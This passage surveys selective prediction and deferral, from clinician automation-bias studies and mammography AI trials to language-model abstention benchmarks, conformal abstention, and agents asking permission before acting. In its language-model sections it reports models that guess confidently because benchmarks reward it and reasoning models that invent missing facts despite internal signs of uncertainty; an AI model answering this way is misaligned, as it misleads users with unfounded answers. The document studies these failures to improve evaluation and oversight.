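In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes have different standard treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of these conditions or none, so each patient requires three decisions. The researchers wrote up 45 cases from real hospital records, each of which at least four physicians had reviewed, and used the physicians' average rating as the true diagnosis.

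Each clinician treated nine of these patients in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, and for three of those six, at least one score was probably wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful scores. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not evidence for or against the condition.

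Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the results don't depend on how well a deferral rule finds errors. To imitate an imperfect rule, they included a few correct scores, about one in nine of those withheld. The table gives the results for the decisions with doubtful scores.

| | No AI | Doubtful scores shown | Doubtful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
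| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who didn't need it (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Didn't treat patients who needed it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Wrong scores made the clinicians less accurate than they were on their own. This is automation bias, excessive reliance on a machine's output. Withholding the scores returned unnecessary treatment to its normal level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment. An evaluation based on past records would have predicted 31%.

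Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the earlier check. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy was not statistically significant, although the rise in untreated conditions was. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could have been chance.

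The order of the cases is another problem. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, and untreated conditions rose about equally in both groups afterwards, so some clinicians may have become less careful during the survey. Untreated conditions did not rise where the model's scores were mostly right, which counts against this explanation, but accurate scores could have offset some carelessness. The clinicians also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes.

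An exploratory analysis compared clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their practice with those who had not. Among the 78 who had, the share of untreated conditions was 35% without AI and 37% when the model deferred. Among the 181 who had not, it rose from 30% to 43%. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

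Deferral may still have made the clinicians more accurate overall. On the 107 of 135 scores that were mostly right, clinicians were correct 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every score, and 83% when the model deferred on the doubtful ones. Weighting both sets of results by the number of scores gives combined accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77% for the three conditions. A deferral rule used in practice would gain less, because it would have to find the wrong scores without knowing the diagnoses.

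In the invented programme, suppose that the message raises the radiologists' error rate on group C by about a third, as it did for untreated conditions. Their error rate rises from 5% to 6.8%, and the team's from 8.75% to 9.2%. The benefit of deferring group C is then smaller than the one estimated from the records, but deferral is still worthwhile, because at the programme's cost of 0.02 per reading the radiologists' error rate would have to reach 10% to cancel the benefit.

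### A task where the message helped

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found the opposite effect. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which a model had deferred. A quarter of the photographs came with no message, a quarter with only a notice that the model had deferred, a quarter with only the model's prediction, and a quarter with both.

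Participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they saw no message and on 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think that participants took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. When the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other three conditions. Correct predictions raised accuracy by less than wrong ones lowered it, because participants already tended to agree with the correct ones.

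Two differences between the tasks could explain the results. Each photograph required only one answer, so when the model abstained, it gave no advice at all. In the hospital cases, the clinicians still saw the model's other scores, which could distract them from the missing score. Looking harder at a photograph may also reveal a distant animal, but a clinician who has read the whole patient record may have nothing more to find.

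Neither study perfectly compares deferral with ordinary work. In the wildlife study, participants saw photographs without a message mixed in with the others, and they knew that an AI model was assisting them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets or for people with different expertise, though the message also helped two wildlife experts who took the survey.

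Both studies support hiding a doubtful prediction from the person who has to decide. The effect of the message is harder to predict, so a clinic would need to test its wording on its own staff.

### Simulations on past records

Results from mammography show how much work deferral could save, but many come from simulations. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a model's reading of a medical image and when to leave the case to clinicians. The company tested it in what it calls "hypothetical medical settings". On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan and an arbitrator settles disagreements. The share of missed cancers was the same, and clinicians would have had 66% less work.

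For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the model's confidence could have produced a significant improvement. These results rely on clinicians' recorded answers, so they don't measure how clinicians react to being handed a case.

A simulation can also shift work to a step for which the records contain little evidence. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in 275,900 past cases. Cancer detection and recall rates were at least about as good as before, and the workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%. But the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Most of those cases had never gone to an arbitrator, so the records can't show how well one would have decided them.

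### Trials with real patients

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided this problem by comparing two complete ways of working. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of that group's scans.

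*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which were not detected at screening but were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

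| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cases discussed at consensus meetings | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

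Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings without a clear increase in either kind of error. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's highest acceptable ratio was 1.20, so the result met that limit, but it doesn't prove that AI support prevents interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity counts every extra detection as a success. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers. AI support led to 76 more cancers being found at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which surfaced later (about 82 with AI support and 93 without it). Some of the remaining 65 might have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also account for part of the difference. Hernström and colleagues found no increase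 in the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, which is reassuring about unnecessary treatment.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every scan, and the AI score determined only whether a second radiologist read it too. The system's coverage was therefore zero, and the trial did not test deferral in the strict sense. It provides good evidence about this way of sharing work but little about letting a machine decide alone.

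The radiologists in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* also saw the risk scores, and for scores of 8 or more they could display marks on suspicious areas after reading the scan unaided. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans if they know that cancer is rare among them, and miss fewer cancers on high-risk scans if they know that it is common there.

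The radiologists were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 of the 490 in this category, so they did not simply follow the scores. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Lång and colleagues still warn that people may rely too much on the system if they believe it is safe. The trial took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so it can't show how less experienced ones would respond.

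Another prospective trial tested a workflow closer to deferral. The AI system classed low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so researchers could compare the two strategies on the same scans. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

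The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy alone found 54 of these and standard reading alone found 24, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Eleven of the cancers that the AI strategy missed were in scans it had classed as low risk, which no radiologist would have read. That is about one missed cancer for every 1,900 such scans. The true rate may be higher, because both strategies could have missed the same cancer.

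Some breast screening programmes already use AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes one such system, used in the Capital Region of Denmark since November 2021. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in Danish screening with AI, workload fell by 33.5%, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 scans, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures come from routine care without random assignment, so other changes in the programme or its patients could explain part of the improvement.

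The results of such studies don't combine into a single figure for the benefit of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a study in which AI assisted a single reader. The pooled estimate was 13% more cancers found, ranging from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this estimate because the three studies addressed different questions.

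### Hard cases without easy ones between them

A person's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, because people and models often find the same cases difficult. In the wildlife data, the model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Without seeing its predictions, participants were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs that the model classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it got wrong.

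An evaluator can allow for this difference by using only the person's past answers on cases that the system would defer. But the person gave those answers when hard cases were mixed with easy ones. In the invented programme, group C made up only a quarter of the scans that radiologists read before deferral, and all of them afterwards. The radiologists might then look more carefully because they expect difficult scans, or they might tire sooner and lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

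The MASAI trial similarly separated scans into one worklist for single reading and another for double reading. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in about one in 1,000 scans on the single-reading list and one in 14 on the double-reading list. The overall results were good, so this separation doesn't have to cause harm. However, the radiologists also had AI marks and risk scores, and the trial did not measure the effect of the separate lists alone.

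### Queues and fading skills

Deferral can reduce total work and still create a queue for the few people who handle the hardest cases. If cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per week, and one reader can handle $\mu$ per week with random variation in reading times, the average time from arrival to decision is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\ \text{weeks}.$$

If arbitration also rose from 3.3% to 12.3% in the invented programme, with its 10,000 scans over fifty weeks, the arbitrator would receive 24.6 cases a week instead of 6.6. With a capacity of 25 a week, the average time to a decision would grow from less than half a working day to two and a half weeks. The arbitrator could still handle every case, and the other radiologists would have less to read, but the patients with the most doubtful scans would wait longest.

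In fraud detection, a purchase can't wait that long. The shop in Leitão and colleagues' example has enough analysts to review 5% of purchases. If its system hands over 8%, then three in eight of those cases need some default decision. Let $s$ be the share of deferred cases that a person decides in time, and $R_0$ the error rate of the default on the rest. Team error becomes

$$\phi R+(1-\phi)\big[sR_H+(1-s)R_0\big].$$

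If the programme's radiologists reach only 80% of group C in time and the model's answers are used for the rest, errors in that group rise from 125 to 160. Raising the penalty for deferral when staff are busy, as the optimal rule does, would shorten the queue, but the model would then decide some cases that a person would have decided better.

These calculations show what can happen but not how often it does. MASAI's list of outcomes includes the number of readings but not waiting time. Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduction in readings for the first 80,000 women would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, but they assumed a rate of 50 scans an hour instead of measuring reading time. If the scans that still need two readers take longer than average, the saving is smaller.

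The evidence on fading skills is thinner still. Radiologists who no longer read routine scans could lose practice at them, which would matter if the model failed and they had to take over. MASAI would probably not have detected such a loss. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI support, so they kept practising unaided reading throughout the trial. Any loss of skill would also have affected their work in both groups. Radiologists with AI support found 20% more cancers than those without it in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the system, but this comparison does not measure how well they read without it.

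### What a claim about team error requires

To claim that deferral reduces team error, an organisation has to measure $R_H$ while people receive cases as they would in use, with the same message, workload and mix of cases. The most direct test randomly assigns incoming cases to the old or new procedure and counts errors on all of them, including cases the system keeps and cases nobody reaches in time. Showing that people improve on the model's decisions also requires a comparison with the model deciding alone, which may be possible only on stored cases.

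Studies need to count false positives and false negatives separately, because the clinicians who saw a deferral message made more errors of one kind but not the other. Follow-up has to be equally long and thorough for both procedures, and for both kept and deferred cases.

In the invented programme, radiologists working alone have an error rate of 10%, and deferring group C should lower it to 8.75%. Such a test would need about 8,500 scans under each procedure, or 20 months of screening in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of the deferral message on group C alone would need about 2,700 scans with the message and 2,700 without it to detect a rise in the radiologists' error rate from 5% to 6.8%. Group C supplies only 2,500 scans a year, so the programme might do better to have several radiologists read stored scans with known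 outcomes, although they may read those less carefully than current patients' scans.

One trial at the start can't detect slow changes in people's habits. The programme could keep assigning a small random share of sessions to unaided reading and track the outcomes. If results got worse only in the unaided sessions, that would suggest people's skills were fading. If they got worse only in the sessions with deferral, more likely causes would be growing reliance on the system or a change in the model's performance.

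## Language models and agents that decline or ask

A model that reads scans gives one of two answers, which a biopsy or a later diagnosis can check. It is harder to tell whether an answer is right, or even whether the model has abstained, when a language model writes free text or an agent built on one carries out a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Engineers have to infer the model's confidence from its text or from repeated answers. In a long task, each decision also affects later ones.

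### Scoring answers and confidence

A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so evaluators often use a second language model as a grader. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked one such grader against hand labels on 240 replies, and the grader matched the labels on 97.1% of them. A simple program that searched for expected phrases matched on only 83.8%. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the program counted 1%.

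An answer can also be partly right. Bai and Jin suggest measuring the loss for a machine-written radiology report by counting the key findings that differ from those in an expert's report. Their e-value method can use this loss once the operator rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

There are several ways to get a confidence score:

- Read off the probability that the model gave to its own words. This can be misleadingly low if the model could have phrased the same answer in many ways.
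- Sample several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree in meaning.
- Ask the model for a percentage.
- Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".

None of these scores is automatically the probability that an answer is correct. The engineer has to recalibrate each score on labelled questions, for example by finding how often answers with a score near 0.9 are correct.

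### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess because common tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

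Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. If the score counts only correct answers, the second model scores 64 to the first's 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Developers who train or choose models by this score will favour the second.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is

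$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. This is Chow's rule with $c = 1-t$. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%). The first model then still scores 60, and the second scores 64 − 36 × 3, or −44.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that existing benchmarks should penalize wrong answers more than abstentions, because a few special tests of honesty would have little influence if all the others rewarded guessing. The instructions must also state how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise a model that answers readily does best when the penalty for errors is small, while one that often abstains does best when the penalty is large, and a developer can't train one model to do well under both.

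### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stating the rule does not ensure that a model follows it. Moon describes a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that abstains on every question.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, while others also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates.

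| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Given only the scoring rule, one model made inconsistent choices on 40% of a larger set of questions, declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. Telling the models the probability that their answer was right hardly helped.

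Prompt wording also affects how often larger models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o made Gemma 3 27B abstain on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made the model abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

An engineer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, with a program that withholds any answer whose recalibrated confidence is too low. On Moon's questions, this program answered 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 75% threshold, one model averaged −0.89 points per question with its raw true-or-false score, and +0.02 after that score was recalibrated on 200 labelled questions. But a program recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another did worse than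 always abstaining, as expected when the population changes.

Training may also teach a model to follow the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a single model whose abstention changes smoothly across closely spaced thresholds. Moon's attempts were less successful. A model trained at thresholds of 50% and 90% answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30% (17%) than at the stricter 50% (31%). Training at four thresholds corrected the order. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer over 90% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from almost none. An operator would need to test the trained behaviour under many prompts before relying on it.

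### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models abstain on unanswerable questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, including questions with false premises, missing facts or answers that nobody knows. In one example from the paper, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing fact counts as abstaining.

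Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. One of them was more accurate than its original on answerable maths and science questions but often invented the missing facts in unanswerable ones. Letting it reason for longer generally raised accuracy without improving abstention, and sometimes made abstention worse.

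This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because developers usually train reasoning with rewards for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one series of models at each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. But the reasoning comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the automatic judge classified abstention correctly in 88% of the replies that people checked.

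Language models often answer despite signs of uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Training aimed at this problem can help. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) handled unanswerable questions about as well as, or better than, much larger general models.

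*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models newer than those in AbstentionBench on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions and the Claude models on 36% to 49%.

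Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Astra had the largest increase, from 63% to about 74%. A model that could identify every right answer would go from 0% to 100%. Developers have evidently made some new models abstain much more often, but the models are still poor at recognising when every option is wrong, which an abstention rate alone would not show.

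### Certified abstention from users' feedback

An operator can certify a language model's abstention threshold like any other once every answer has a confidence score and a grade. For multiple-choice questions, Salem and colleagues use the probability of the chosen option as the score and try 100 thresholds taken from the calibration data. With longer answers, the operator can remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer, as Prinster and colleagues do in their medical test.

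These methods need calibration data with known answers. A deployed chatbot may get only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it shows. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, present a method that learns the threshold from this feedback:

1. For each question, the system draws a threshold at random from 1,000 candidates, giving more weight to those that have done well.
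2. The model writes an answer. The system shows it if its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise says "I don't know".
3. The user rates any answer shown, and the system updates the weights.

After rescaling, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and $\alpha+1/\sqrt{T}$ for abstaining, where $\alpha$ is the error limit and $T$ is the number of questions. With a 10% limit and 15,000 questions, the loss for abstaining is about 0.108. This is again Chow's rule, so with a good confidence score and enough questions, the average error should fall below the limit.

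A rating of an answer with a confidence of 0.7 applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because each of them would have shown the answer. If the system withholds an answer, nobody learns whether it was right, so the system corrects for these selective labels with importance weights. Sharing ratings among 1,000 thresholds makes the bound on regret about 32 times smaller than that of a standard bandit algorithm.

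Lee and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where GPT-5.4 answered questions about short texts and a smaller model played the user. With a 10% limit on the error rate among the answers shown, that rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. The proven 95% guarantee is much weaker. If the system answers half of the questions, the guarantee allows an error rate of about 30% after 15,000 questions and about 12% after 1.5 million.

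Unlike ordinary certificates, the guarantee holds even if users choose questions in response to earlier answers. But it covers only the average over the whole stream. In another test with a 10% limit, 80% of the 60,000 questions came from a harder dataset, and the error rate reached 13.8%.

It also counts only the errors that the feedback reports. In most of the tests, the feedback came from a model that agreed with human graders on about 92% of a sample of answers. If that model misjudges 8% of the answers shown, a measured error rate of 10% could mean a true rate from 2% to 18%. Real users may be less reliable, since many never rate answers and some will approve of a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

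### Agents that ask before acting

An agent may be able to edit files, send messages and run programs. Before taking a step, it can ask a person for missing information or for permission. Asking for permission defers the decision about that step to the person.

Whether a request is worthwhile depends on the possible harm as well as the agent's confidence. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is wrong, $D$ the harm it would then do, $r$ the chance that the person would stop a wrong action, and $k$ the cost of the interruption. If the person never blocks a right action, asking is worthwhile when

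$$r\,p\,D>k .$$

Suppose an office agent's request takes two minutes of someone's time, and the person would stop 80% of wrong actions (invented figures).

| Action | Chance that it is wrong | Time to repair the harm | Average time saved by asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an appointment | 10% | 10 minutes | 0.8 minutes | no |
| Delete old records | 1% | 5,000 minutes | 40 minutes | yes |

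A threshold on confidence alone could do the opposite, asking about the appointment and deleting the records.

If the reviewer approves almost everything without looking and stops only 2% of wrong actions, asking before the deletion saves one minute on average but takes two. Under the formula, the agent should not ask, even though the deletion is as dangerous as before. The organisation should improve the review or remove the agent's ability to delete records.

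The approval rate alone does not show how carefully people review requests. If 2% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, but so does one who refuses 2% at random. Someone who approves every request without reading it approves 100%. To tell the first two apart, the organisation has to check whether the refusals were right.

An evaluation also has to check the actions the agent did not ask about. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and asks a reviewer about 500 of them, 40 of which are wrong. Reviewers then examine a random 1,000 of the other 9,500 and find 2 wrong, which suggests about 19 wrong actions among the 9,500. The agent therefore asked about 40 of roughly 59 wrong actions, or 68%. If it had chosen the 500 at random, they would have included only about 3 wrong actions. The 68% is a rough estimate, because the 95% upper bound on wrong actions among the 9,500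 is about 60, which would lower it to 40%.

An agent can also be confident that an action will work but have no authority to take it. Better calibration alone would not solve this problem, because calibration concerns whether an answer is right. Limits on an agent's actions are safer when the software that carries out those actions enforces them than when they depend on the agent's own judgement, for the same reason that a threshold works better outside the model.

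### When steps depend on one another

The proofs behind most certificates require exchangeable cases, but the steps of a task are not exchangeable. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may make ten more errors because of it. Its prompt also changes at every step because it includes the results of earlier steps, and Moon's experiments show how much a single added line can change abstention.

A low error rate per step is a poor guide to how many tasks will contain an error. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and errors are independent, about 39% of 50-step tasks contain at least one error. That share could be as low as 1% if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, and it is 50% if no task has more than one error.

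This upper limit holds however errors at different steps depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. To use this limit to keep task failures below 5%, the operator must certify an average error rate of 0.1% per step. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 2,995 error-free steps, each from a different task so that they are independent.

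Treating the whole task as one case is far easier. Tasks from different users may be roughly independent even though the steps within each task are not, and if so, the usual binomial bound applies. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes 59 tasks without a failure. The operator has to decide in advance how to count a task that the agent abandons partway, since stopping may leave a database partly changed.

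Calibration tasks are harder to reuse than scans because a different threshold for asking changes what the agent does next. A recorded run is valid for the new threshold only up to the first step where the two thresholds lead to different choices. Importance weighting can correct for this in principle, but the weights multiply across steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of about 117, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. The operator may therefore have to run the tasks again for each threshold.

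Lee and colleagues' guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence if someone grades every step that the agent takes without asking, but it limits only the average error rate, which is a poor fit for long tasks. In 100 tasks of 50 steps each, a 2% limit on errors per step allows 100 errors if the agent never asks, enough to spoil every task with one error each.
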